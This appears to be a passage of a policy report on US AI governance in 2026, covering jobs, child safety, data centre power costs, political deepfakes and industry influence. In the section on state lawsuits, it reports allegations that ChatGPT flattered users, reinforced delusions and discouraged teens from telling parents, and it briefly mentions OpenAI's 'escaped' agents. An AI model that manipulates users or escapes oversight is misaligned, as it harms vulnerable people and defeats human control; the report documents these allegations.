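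There may also be time to adjust. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs will change radically and people will have to adapt a great deal. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* starts from similar premises. It expects uneven effects and recommends targeted policies that can change with the evidence, rather than sweeping intervention.

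The first argument against waiting is that AI could displace people faster than the country can retrain them. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* cites forecasts ranging from modest effects in the near term to large ones within one to five years. A training course for a new occupation can take two years, and the government took a year to open a research hub.

The administration has made training its main response, but retraining may not work very well even when there is time for it. A large randomised study of the main federal programmes, published by the research firm Mathematica in 2017, found that help from career counsellors raised people's earnings, but that also offering them money for training did little to raise earnings further in the 30 months the researchers followed them. *Preparing American Students and Workers for the AI Workforce Transformation*, from the Foundation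 for American Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to technology companies, calls government-sponsored training "of questionable value".

The second argument is that somebody has to collect data on hiring and work before AI changes them, because nobody can run that survey afterwards. To learn whether AI reduced hiring at insurance companies, for example, a researcher needs to know how those companies hired and what their staff did before they adopted it.

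The case for waiting is much weaker against this second argument, because measuring AI's effects doesn't block any gains. Even the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, wants the Labor Department to require large firms and government agencies to report how AI affects their jobs and wages. It supports this reporting even though its *AI and the Labor Market* concludes that the predicted unemployment has not appeared and that any effect of AI on total employment is probably positive.

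Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, worries that "unrealistic denials of risks" will keep people from facing hard choices. His example in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) is the Council. It had about 35 people when he ran it, and he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. Many friends and former colleagues objected. He also thinks that whether AI could replace the Council's junior economists is a different question from whether it should, since people learn to be senior economists by doing junior work.

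### Making companies report

The simplest proposals in Congress would only require reporting. In November 2025 Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, how many they were retraining, and how many positions they had left unfilled. The last figure matters most if the Stanford study is right, because employers can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off.

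A second bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve federal forecasts, collect data on which firms adopt AI, and require companies to disclose AI-related layoffs, according to AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025*. In July 2026, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) described another push for better data, by two senators from different parties. Experts told Roll Call that AI might change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment, which is another reason to collect data on more than layoffs.

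All such bills would be difficult to apply because employers would have to judge the cause of their own decisions. A bank that closes a call centre after buying a chatbot and losing customers could honestly give either as the reason. New York added a question about automation to its official layoff notices in March 2025, and hardly any employer answered yes in the early months.

By December 2026, Giella counted three states that require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs. New York's legislature has also passed a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce. The bill was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

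### Supporting workers and sharing the gains

Other proposals would spend money. On 23 October, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. This condition addresses part of the argument for waiting, because the extra benefits would cost little if the job losses never came. With unemployment at 4%, the bill would have no effect now.

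Wage insurance helps people who find a new job that pays less. Under an earlier federal programme for workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign trade, the government paid half the difference between the old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A worker who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that eligible workers returned to work sooner, and that the programme probably paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. The programme has been closed to new groups of workers since July 2022, and Congress has not replaced it with a version for people displaced by AI.

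Unemployment benefits and wage insurance both depend on previous earnings, so neither would do much for a graduate who cannot find a first job. Apprenticeships, the administration's favourite programme, suit such graduates better and may be more useful than the record on training suggests, provided that employers create them in the occupations where hiring has fallen.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. It would create a federal trust fund for workers and communities, financed by the companies that benefit most from AI, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*. The money would go to job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes supporters including Raimondo, the presidents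 of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner whom Trump fired.

The main objection to a tax like this is that it could discourage companies from using AI where it would do the most good. How much it did so would depend on what Congress taxed. A charge for each job automated would make automation more expensive, and officials would have to decide which jobs counted as automated. A tax on profits would fall mainly on companies that had already gained. The current tax code isn't neutral between workers and automation either. Employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, while since July 2025 they have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment and much software immediately.

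Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, and has called for a "robot tax" and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, but they produced that figure with ChatGPT's help and it deserves little weight.

Public ownership is another way to share the gains. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. A national fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay a similar dividend, so people would benefit even if wages fell behind profits. But the fund would create the same conflict of interest as the government's stake in Intel.

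Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, thinks cash payments are the wrong priority. Irwin and Brown report that he wants the government to maintain full employment by using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions, and that a government cheque does not give them this bargaining power.

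| Proposal | Who would act or pay | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Warner reporting bill | Large companies and federal agencies report | Introduced November 2025, not passed |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Government collects data; companies disclose layoffs | Introduced 2025, not passed |
| Kelly's trust fund | Companies that gain most from AI pay | Introduced September 2026, not passed |
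| Wyden's longer unemployment benefits | Government pays if joblessness jumps | Introduced October 2026, not passed |
| Wage insurance | Government pays part of lost wages | Earlier trade programme closed to new groups since 2022 |
| National fund holding AI shares | Public owns part of the industry | An idea, with no programme in place |

Like the pending safety bills, these four will lapse in January. If their sponsors reintroduce them, they may find some unexpected support in the final report of a bipartisan task force that Nvidia ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology policy group. The 19 recommendations in the report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, published in December, cover labour data, education, support for workers and the distribution of AI's economic gains, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*. The task force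 wants governments, employers and unions to design or carry out the recommendations within 12 to 24 months. Nvidia and SCSP are also founding partners of the Labor Department's hub.

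## Who deals with harm to children, households and elections?

Mostly the states do. The federal government has a law against sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) and a voluntary pledge on electricity costs, but no general rule requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

| Harm | What the federal government does | What it leaves to companies | Who else acts |
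|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that endanger children | Punishes people who publish sexual deepfakes; studies companion chatbots | Age checks, parental controls and how a chatbot behaves | State legislators, attorneys general and families who sue |
| Higher electricity bills from data centres | Brokered a voluntary pledge | Negotiating their own rates with utilities | State utility regulators and local councils |
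| Deceptive AI in political ads | Applies an old law against a narrow type of fraud | Labelling rules on social media | About 30 states |

### Children and chatbots

Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, after Melania Trump campaigned for it and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

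Civil liberties groups worry that platforms will meet the deadline by deleting lawful material without checking it, and the act has no specific penalty for a false request. In March 2025, Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

The act covers images, not conversations, so it doesn't help a teenager whose chatbot gives dangerous advice. In September 2025 the trade commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits and profit from keeping users engaged. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years, and the commission published a similar one on social media in September 2024 after ordering it in December 2020.

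Congress could act faster. In October 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from children. The White House has also asked Congress for a child-protection law, but in June 2026 ABC News still described Congress as stalled on AI regulation. Meanwhile, a growing number of Republican-led and Democratic-led states have restricted how chatbots deal with children. A California law in force since January 2026, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

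#### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general and that Florida had sued in June. The eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had told it.

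The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They argue that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about how well it had tested ChatGPT. The suits also cover OpenAI's escaped AI agents, which California focused on in its own case a month later.

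OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards on subjects such as suicide. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all predate the launch. But in October Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company had a safe version for teenagers.

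The lawsuits partly support the administration's view that existing law is enough, since the states didn't need a new statute to sue. The same method worked against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. However, 42 attorneys general had begun that litigation in 2023, so a child who was 13 when they sued was about 16 when Meta settled.

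A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI now says it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". A federal statute would bind the whole industry more directly than eight lawsuits against OpenAI would.

#### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to invented characters, and several families sued it over the deaths or injuries of their children. One plaintiff was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025 and agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026. No federal rule required the change, so the lawsuits and bad publicity probably contributed to it.

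The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. It had once been worth more than $1 billion, but its platform sold at auction in early December for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Anyone who wins damages from a bankrupt company usually has to share what is left with its other creditors. Liability therefore protects families less against a start-up than against Meta, although a start-up's chatbot can be just as harmful.

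The bankruptcy also put users' private conversations up for sale. Forty-two attorneys general objected, TechSpot reported in November. Character.AI says adults' data will move to the buyer, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not.

### Electricity bills near data centres

American households' electricity costs rose by 6% in 2025, according to the news site Parameter, roughly twice as fast as prices in general. Data centres caused some of the increase, but their share varies greatly from place to place.

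The most detailed estimates come from PJM, the grid operator for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available when demand is highest, and customers pay for this through their bills. In the July 2024 auction, the price in most of the region rose ninefold. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total, or 63%, to existing and expected data centres. For that auction and the next two combined, the monitor attributed $23.1 billion of $47.2 billion, or 49%, to data centres. These payments are one part of customers' bills, which also cover fuel, power lines and local wires.

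Nationally, however, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states with faster growth in electricity demand had generally seen smaller price rises between 2019 and 2024. The two findings are compatible because a large new customer helps to pay for existing lines and power stations when a grid has spare capacity, but pushes up the price for everyone when capacity is short. Parameter cites a projection that data centres could use as much as 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, so more regions may end up in PJM's position.

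#### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The administration's answer is a pledge that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed at the White House on 4 March 2026. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, lists three promises that would protect other customers:

- The companies will build, bring or buy enough new power generation to meet their needs.
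- They will pay for all the grid upgrades that their data centres require.
- They will pay for the power and infrastructure set aside for them even if they don't use it.

The first promise matters because a data centre can pay for its own electricity and still raise other people's bills. Suppose a region buys 100 units of capacity at $50 each. A new data centre needs five more, and the extra demand raises the price of every unit to $60. The data centre pays $300 for its five units, but the other customers together now pay $6,000 instead of $5,000. Only new supply would bring the price back down, and a gas-fired power station can take years to build, while a data centre may be ready much sooner.

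The third promise protects customers if a data centre closes or never opens. If a utility spends $300 million on new lines for a data centre and recovers the cost over 30 years, it collects $10 million a year, ignoring interest. If the data centre closes after five years, other customers could be left with the remaining $250 million. A contract that obliged the data centre's owner to pay for 12 years would reduce that to $180 million. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) doesn't specify how long contracts should last. It says the companies "guarantee" that households' costs will not rise, and also that they will "voluntarily negotiate" their rates with utilities and state governments.

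The practical case for a pledge is that state regulators, not presidents, set most household electricity rates, and a public promise gives those regulators something to hold the companies to. The companies also have a reason to keep it, because angry residents can block their projects. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) calls the signing a "major victory" for working families.

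Critics mainly object that a company faces no consequences for breaking the pledge. Inside Climate News called the pledge nonbinding and unlikely to lower bills soon, and noted that utilities and regulators would have to make it work. It also quoted Trump's explanation at the signing that data centres "need some P.R. help".

Some states had already gone further. In July 2025, eight months before the pledge, Ohio's utility regulator approved a binding rule for the state's largest data centre market. New data centres there must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

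The federal government has more power over regional electricity markets, which cross state lines. In January 2026, the administration and a group of governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power stations through 15-year contracts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) described this as unprecedented action that would lead to the largest power plant development in American history. The auction was only a request at that point, but an auction with binding contracts would deal with the shortage more directly than the pledge does.

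#### Local opposition

The pledge has not made data centres popular. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. A protester in Sugarloaf Township, Pennsylvania, described joining people who "might not be like-minded on a lot of things". Opponents also complain about noise, water use and the loss of farmland, so even a perfect pledge on electricity bills would not end the opposition.

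At the White House in September, Trump said technology executives had agreed to give local schools more money or take steps to reduce energy costs. "Data centers are going to be very popular," Rugaber and colleagues quoted him as saying. Trump also suggested that continued opposition would force the companies to build overseas. Local councils have bargaining power because such a move would hurt the administration's plans. They can refuse planning permission, or grant it in return for commitments in a contract they can enforce.

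### AI in political advertising

Political campaigns barely used AI in their advertising in 2024, but it was common by the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, updated its count through the year:

| Period | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 campaigns | Not stated | Under $50,000 |
| 2026 campaigns, to late May | 33 | About $20 million |
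| To early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a total from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans. The $187 million is still small compared with the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had predicted for all political advertising in the 2026 elections.

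More than 70% of the 220 videos found by October did not disclose their use of AI. The true share is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that researchers found some of the ads by searching for AI disclaimers, so they were more likely to miss ads without one. But an unlabelled ad isn't necessarily deceptive, since some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake.

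Other ads invented speech, including one for the Republican Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. It showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue about God and gender. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads can influence voters who know they are fake, and may lead others to stop believing anything. His concern is reasonable, but there is little evidence so far on whether AI ads changed any election result.

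#### What federal law covers

The federal government decided against a disclosure rule before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) rejected a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen for a rule on deceptive AI. The FEC said its existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" already applied to every technology (*Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). This interpretation is only guidance and does not bind campaigns, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*.

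The ban is narrow. It bars candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and bars anyone from pretending to represent a candidate or party to raise money. It probably doesn't cover the Talarico video, which Paxton's campaign released as its own ad. An independent group could run a similar video with even less risk, because the first part of the ban applies only to candidates and their agents.

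The FEC could not enforce the existing fraud law during the campaign because it had too few members. It needs four votes to take most important actions, but it had only two members weeks before the midterms, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). The administration shares responsibility for the vacancies, since presidents nominate commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Trump had also removed one commissioner in February 2025.

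#### The states' rules

By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed AI laws that apply to political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. (Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) counts 29, presumably using a narrower definition.) Most require a label. Some ban realistic fakes meant to deceive voters, and others let people sue over the unauthorised use of their face or voice. As the election site FiftyPlusOne points out, many limits apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, which leaves campaigns free to use deepfakes for most of the year.

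Even a clear law may do little during a campaign, because a fine after the election would not undo any effect an ad had on voters. New York requires political ads to disclose AI, but Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an unlabeled ad with AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August (Goldin, 2026, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*).

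Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own disclosure rules for political ads. These rules can work faster than a court, but a company can change them at any time, and they don't apply to television.

#### Would a federal label be worth having?

The best argument against new rules is free speech. Courts have struck down laws in California and Hawaii under the First Amendment, and the Wiley briefing attributes this to the laws' failure to exempt satire. A president's appointees might also be tempted to treat mockery of the president as deception. These objections are strong against a ban but weaker against a labeling requirement. *Citizens United* (2010) let companies spend freely on elections, but eight of the nine justices in that case upheld a requirement that ads disclose who paid for them.

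In *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Public Citizen had argued that the election commission should deter deepfakes before they spread. A sensible rule might require labels only on realistic depictions of real people saying or doing things they never did. A generic AI-generated handshake would need no label, so voters would not see so many warnings that they ignored them all. Enforcing the rule would still require a functioning commission.

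A rule requiring labels on AI ads would currently affect mostly Republican campaigns, since they run most of those ads. That may make a Republican administration less willing to adopt one, though there is no direct evidence that this is why no rule exists. Democrats have used AI too, and might use it more in 2028.

### Why the administration makes an exception for children

The administration asks Congress for child-safety rules and exempts state child-safety laws from the preemption it wants. For other harms, it relies on pledges or older laws. This is probably partly because child-safety rules put little burden on frontier developers. An age check on a companion app doesn't delay the training of a new model, so it hardly affects the race with China. Harm to children is also easier to demonstrate than a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because there are victims, families and records of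 what the chatbot wrote.

Politics is probably at least as important. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, and it would be hard to persuade them that the federal government should stop states from protecting children. When senators tried to save the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, they offered to exempt laws on children's online safety. The exception may therefore help the administration seek to preempt other state laws.

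The exception has limits. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish fake nudes and requires platforms to remove the images. Minnesota banned the nudification software that creates them, and the Justice Department sided with xAI in a filing against the ban. This suggests that the administration is more willing to punish the misuse of AI than to restrict what companies may build, even when the law protects children among others. For adult victims, federal law mostly begins to help once someone has published the image or threatened to.

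## Why does the administration defer, and does the public agree?

The administration defers to technology companies partly because its leading officials mostly believe in light regulation, and partly because many of them and their closest advisers come from those companies or the firms that invest in them. These two causes are hard to separate, but together they explain more of the deference than the government's shortage of experts, which the administration has partly created. Most Americans want a more cautious policy. In November, voters opposed data centres in almost every local ballot measure on them, but there is little evidence that AI decided who won Congress.

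### Telling the explanations apart

A venture capitalist who joins the government may sincerely believe that rules would hand the lead to China, and may also own shares that would rise if other officials agreed. Motives are therefore hard to read. But conviction, industry influence and lack of expertise would sometimes lead officials to act differently:

| Situation | Officials acting on conviction | Officials following the industry | Officials short of expertise |
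|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories ask for a slower pace | Refuse | Listen | Ask for advice |
| A chipmaker wants to sell more to China | Refuse | Agree | Could do either |
| A rule would make developers report their safety tests | Oppose it as a step towards heavier rules | Oppose it if developers do | Want it for the information |

Trump refused when the heads of several laboratories asked for a slower pace in September, which is consistent with his acting out of conviction. He let Nvidia sell stronger chips to China after Jensen Huang lobbied him, which suggests that industry influence also matters. A shortage of expertise is a hard way to explain why he ended Biden's reporting requirement on his first day, because a government that knows too little about AI has good reason to keep the reports.

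The first of these cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because different parts of the industry have different interests. Some laboratories are worried and want a slowdown, but one could cost investors and chipmakers a lot of money. Trump's refusal may therefore have pleased investors and chipmakers while disappointing those laboratories.

The timing also supports the view that the administration defers out of conviction. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order in their July 2024 platform, more than a year before the industry's largest political committee existed. Trump has treated other industries similarly, telling agencies in January 2025 to find ten rules to repeal for each new one. Scott Kupor rejected the charge that the administration was asleep at the wheel, and told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. But technology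 money had also reached the campaign by the time of the platform. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support for Trump that month, and Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election.

### Officials' careers and investments

Several officials who shape AI policy used to work in technology investment. Kupor was managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vance was a venture capitalist before he entered the Senate. Michael Kratsios worked for the investor Peter Thiel and later for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. This experience helps them spot rules that would not work, but it also means they have probably heard the case against regulation many times from people they trust. It doesn't show that any of them acted improperly.

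David Sacks's investments raise a more specific problem, because federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver. *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, by The Lever, quotes a memo of 5 March 2025 that cleared Sacks to work on general policy for the cryptocurrency industry. A separate waiver covered AI. Sacks sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with links to AI, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). In the same report, Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers".

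The *New York Times* concluded in late 2025 that Sacks had positioned himself to benefit personally from his government role. Sacks denied it (Fortune, 2025) and could point to real sacrifices. *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. The figure of 400 investments also doesn't show how much they are worth, and nearly every software company now has some link to AI.

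Sacks's temporary status came with looser ethics rules as well as the 130-day limit. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) asked him how many days he had served. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026), a critical profile by a watchdog group, reports that he still advises Trump and that Craft's investments include the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding company Replit.

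Sacks might give the same advice if he owned nothing, so none of this shows that an investment changed a decision. But when an official has a waiver, the public cannot know whether one did, which is why the law normally requires officials to sell the investment or stay out of decisions that affect it.

### Company staff inside agencies

The US Tech Force brings company employees into the government. Kupor's personnel office launched it in December 2025 to recruit engineers and data scientists. It aims to place about 1,000 people in federal agencies for two years each, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Recruits can apply from anywhere, but about 30 companies, including Microsoft, Uber and Anduril, also supply managers. These managers can take leave instead of resigning, according to Nextgov's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends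 application deadline* (2026). Nine more companies, including Cisco and Scale AI, joined later.

Many technology workers are paid partly in shares that they receive only after several years. Federal law forbids private employers from paying officials for their government work, so it was unclear whether recruits could keep such shares. MeriTalk reported that the Justice Department decided they can in certain circumstances. The personnel office had called the uncertainty an "existential challenge" because nearly everyone it might recruit from the private sector is paid this way. That concern is fair, but a manager on leave from Microsoft, for example, would still have a reason to care about Microsoft's share price while helping an agency choose software.

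Kupor argues that people should be able to move more easily between business and government. In April, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that he did not rule out conflicts of interest in the programme. In August, the watchdog group CREW (2026) filed a complaint asking the personnel office's inspector general to investigate Kupor himself, alleging that he had held shares in the trading company Robinhood while promoting it as a Tech Force partner.

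### Donations and election spending

AI industry sources gave more than $207 million to candidates, parties and political committees for the 2026 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The tracker lists $42 million of this under Trump. Most of that presumably went to groups that support him, because the law caps direct gifts to a candidate at a few thousand dollars. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to his 2025 inauguration.

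Leading the Future, a super PAC, was the largest recipient, with $75.1 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, which is close to the administration's position. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
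|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's House primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

These figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), except for Amodei's gift, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported. Anthropic's own gifts went to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

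Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future showed that opposing the industry could be politically risky, but it didn't get a candidate friendlier to the industry.

After the primaries, the two networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

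AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) combined this with the cryptocurrency industry's spending and found that most of the money in competitive races had backed losers. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, money spent on a candidate who was going to win anyway can buy goodwill, and a member of Congress who remembers Bores may hesitate to sponsor a safety bill.

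This spending can't explain how the policy began, because Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and published his action plan. Gifts also don't reliably protect a company. Brockman was one of the largest donors, but the government still slowed an OpenAI release in June 2026 and confirmed in September that it was investigating the company.

Access seems to matter more than donations. Policy soon followed both the call from Sacks that stopped the May order and Mark Zuckerberg's draft of the White House Accord, so they are better evidence of influence than any election result. But both men were urging Trump towards something he already favoured. Records of meetings and early drafts could show whether companies changed his mind or only gave him arguments. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand some of those records.

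### Does the government know enough to regulate?

CAISI's budget is small for its task. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million of that, and the rest comes from a government loan fund for technology. At $250,000 per specialist per year, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing power.

That money has to pay for both work with five developers and tests of foreign models. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations and create initial standards, would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who has proposed putting the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The AI super PACs spent about five times CAISI's annual budget on the midterms.

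Some of Trump's allies accept that this is a problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that for years the government lacked "the staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to foresee where AI was going. It recommends that Congress increase CAISI's funding and protect its mission from political turnover. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a legal basis and a small increase in funding.

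But the administration made the shortage worse. Nextgov reported that about 322,000 federal employees, including technologists, left the government between January and November 2025. The Tech Force would replace at most a small part of these losses.

Lack of expertise helps explain why officials leave testing to developers, who know their models best. It does not explain well why they oppose laws that would make companies hire outside auditors, because the auditors would do the technical work. Officials also acted without fully understanding Claude when they restricted its export and excluded it from military contracts.

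### Divisions within the parties

Republicans who oppose deferring to the industry have different reasons. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wants compulsory testing of frontier models. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is mainly concerned about workers, children and the power of large technology companies. A bill he introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they joined an Energy Department testing programme. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, largely because they wanted to keep their states' powers.

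The technology investors have had more influence over Trump so far, though not in every dispute. After the June export letter, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for terms closer to Sacks's views, according to Transformer. Bannon and Hawley would go much further than any of these officials, but neither has a post in the administration.

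Democrats disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, would ban superintelligence and has called for a pause in building data centres, while Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported the 2025 moratorium. Mark Warner, who would make reviews mandatory, and Lori Trahan, who would trade limits on state laws for federal duties, fall in between. Gavin Newsom has moved within this range, vetoing a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signing SB 53 a year later. Sanders and Bannon agree on little else, but both have called for federal action on AI. An alliance of left and right populists could support a particular bill, such as one on testing or children, but would be harder to sustain on tax or welfare.

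### What Americans tell pollsters

Two national polls in September 2026 asked about the main issues directly. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported the Reuters/Ipsos results, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported the AP-NORC results, which appeared in October. The questions below are paraphrased.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
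|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September; 1,277 adults, online; margin of error 3 points | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they had not |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same | Whether safe, responsible development or staying ahead of the world matters more | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
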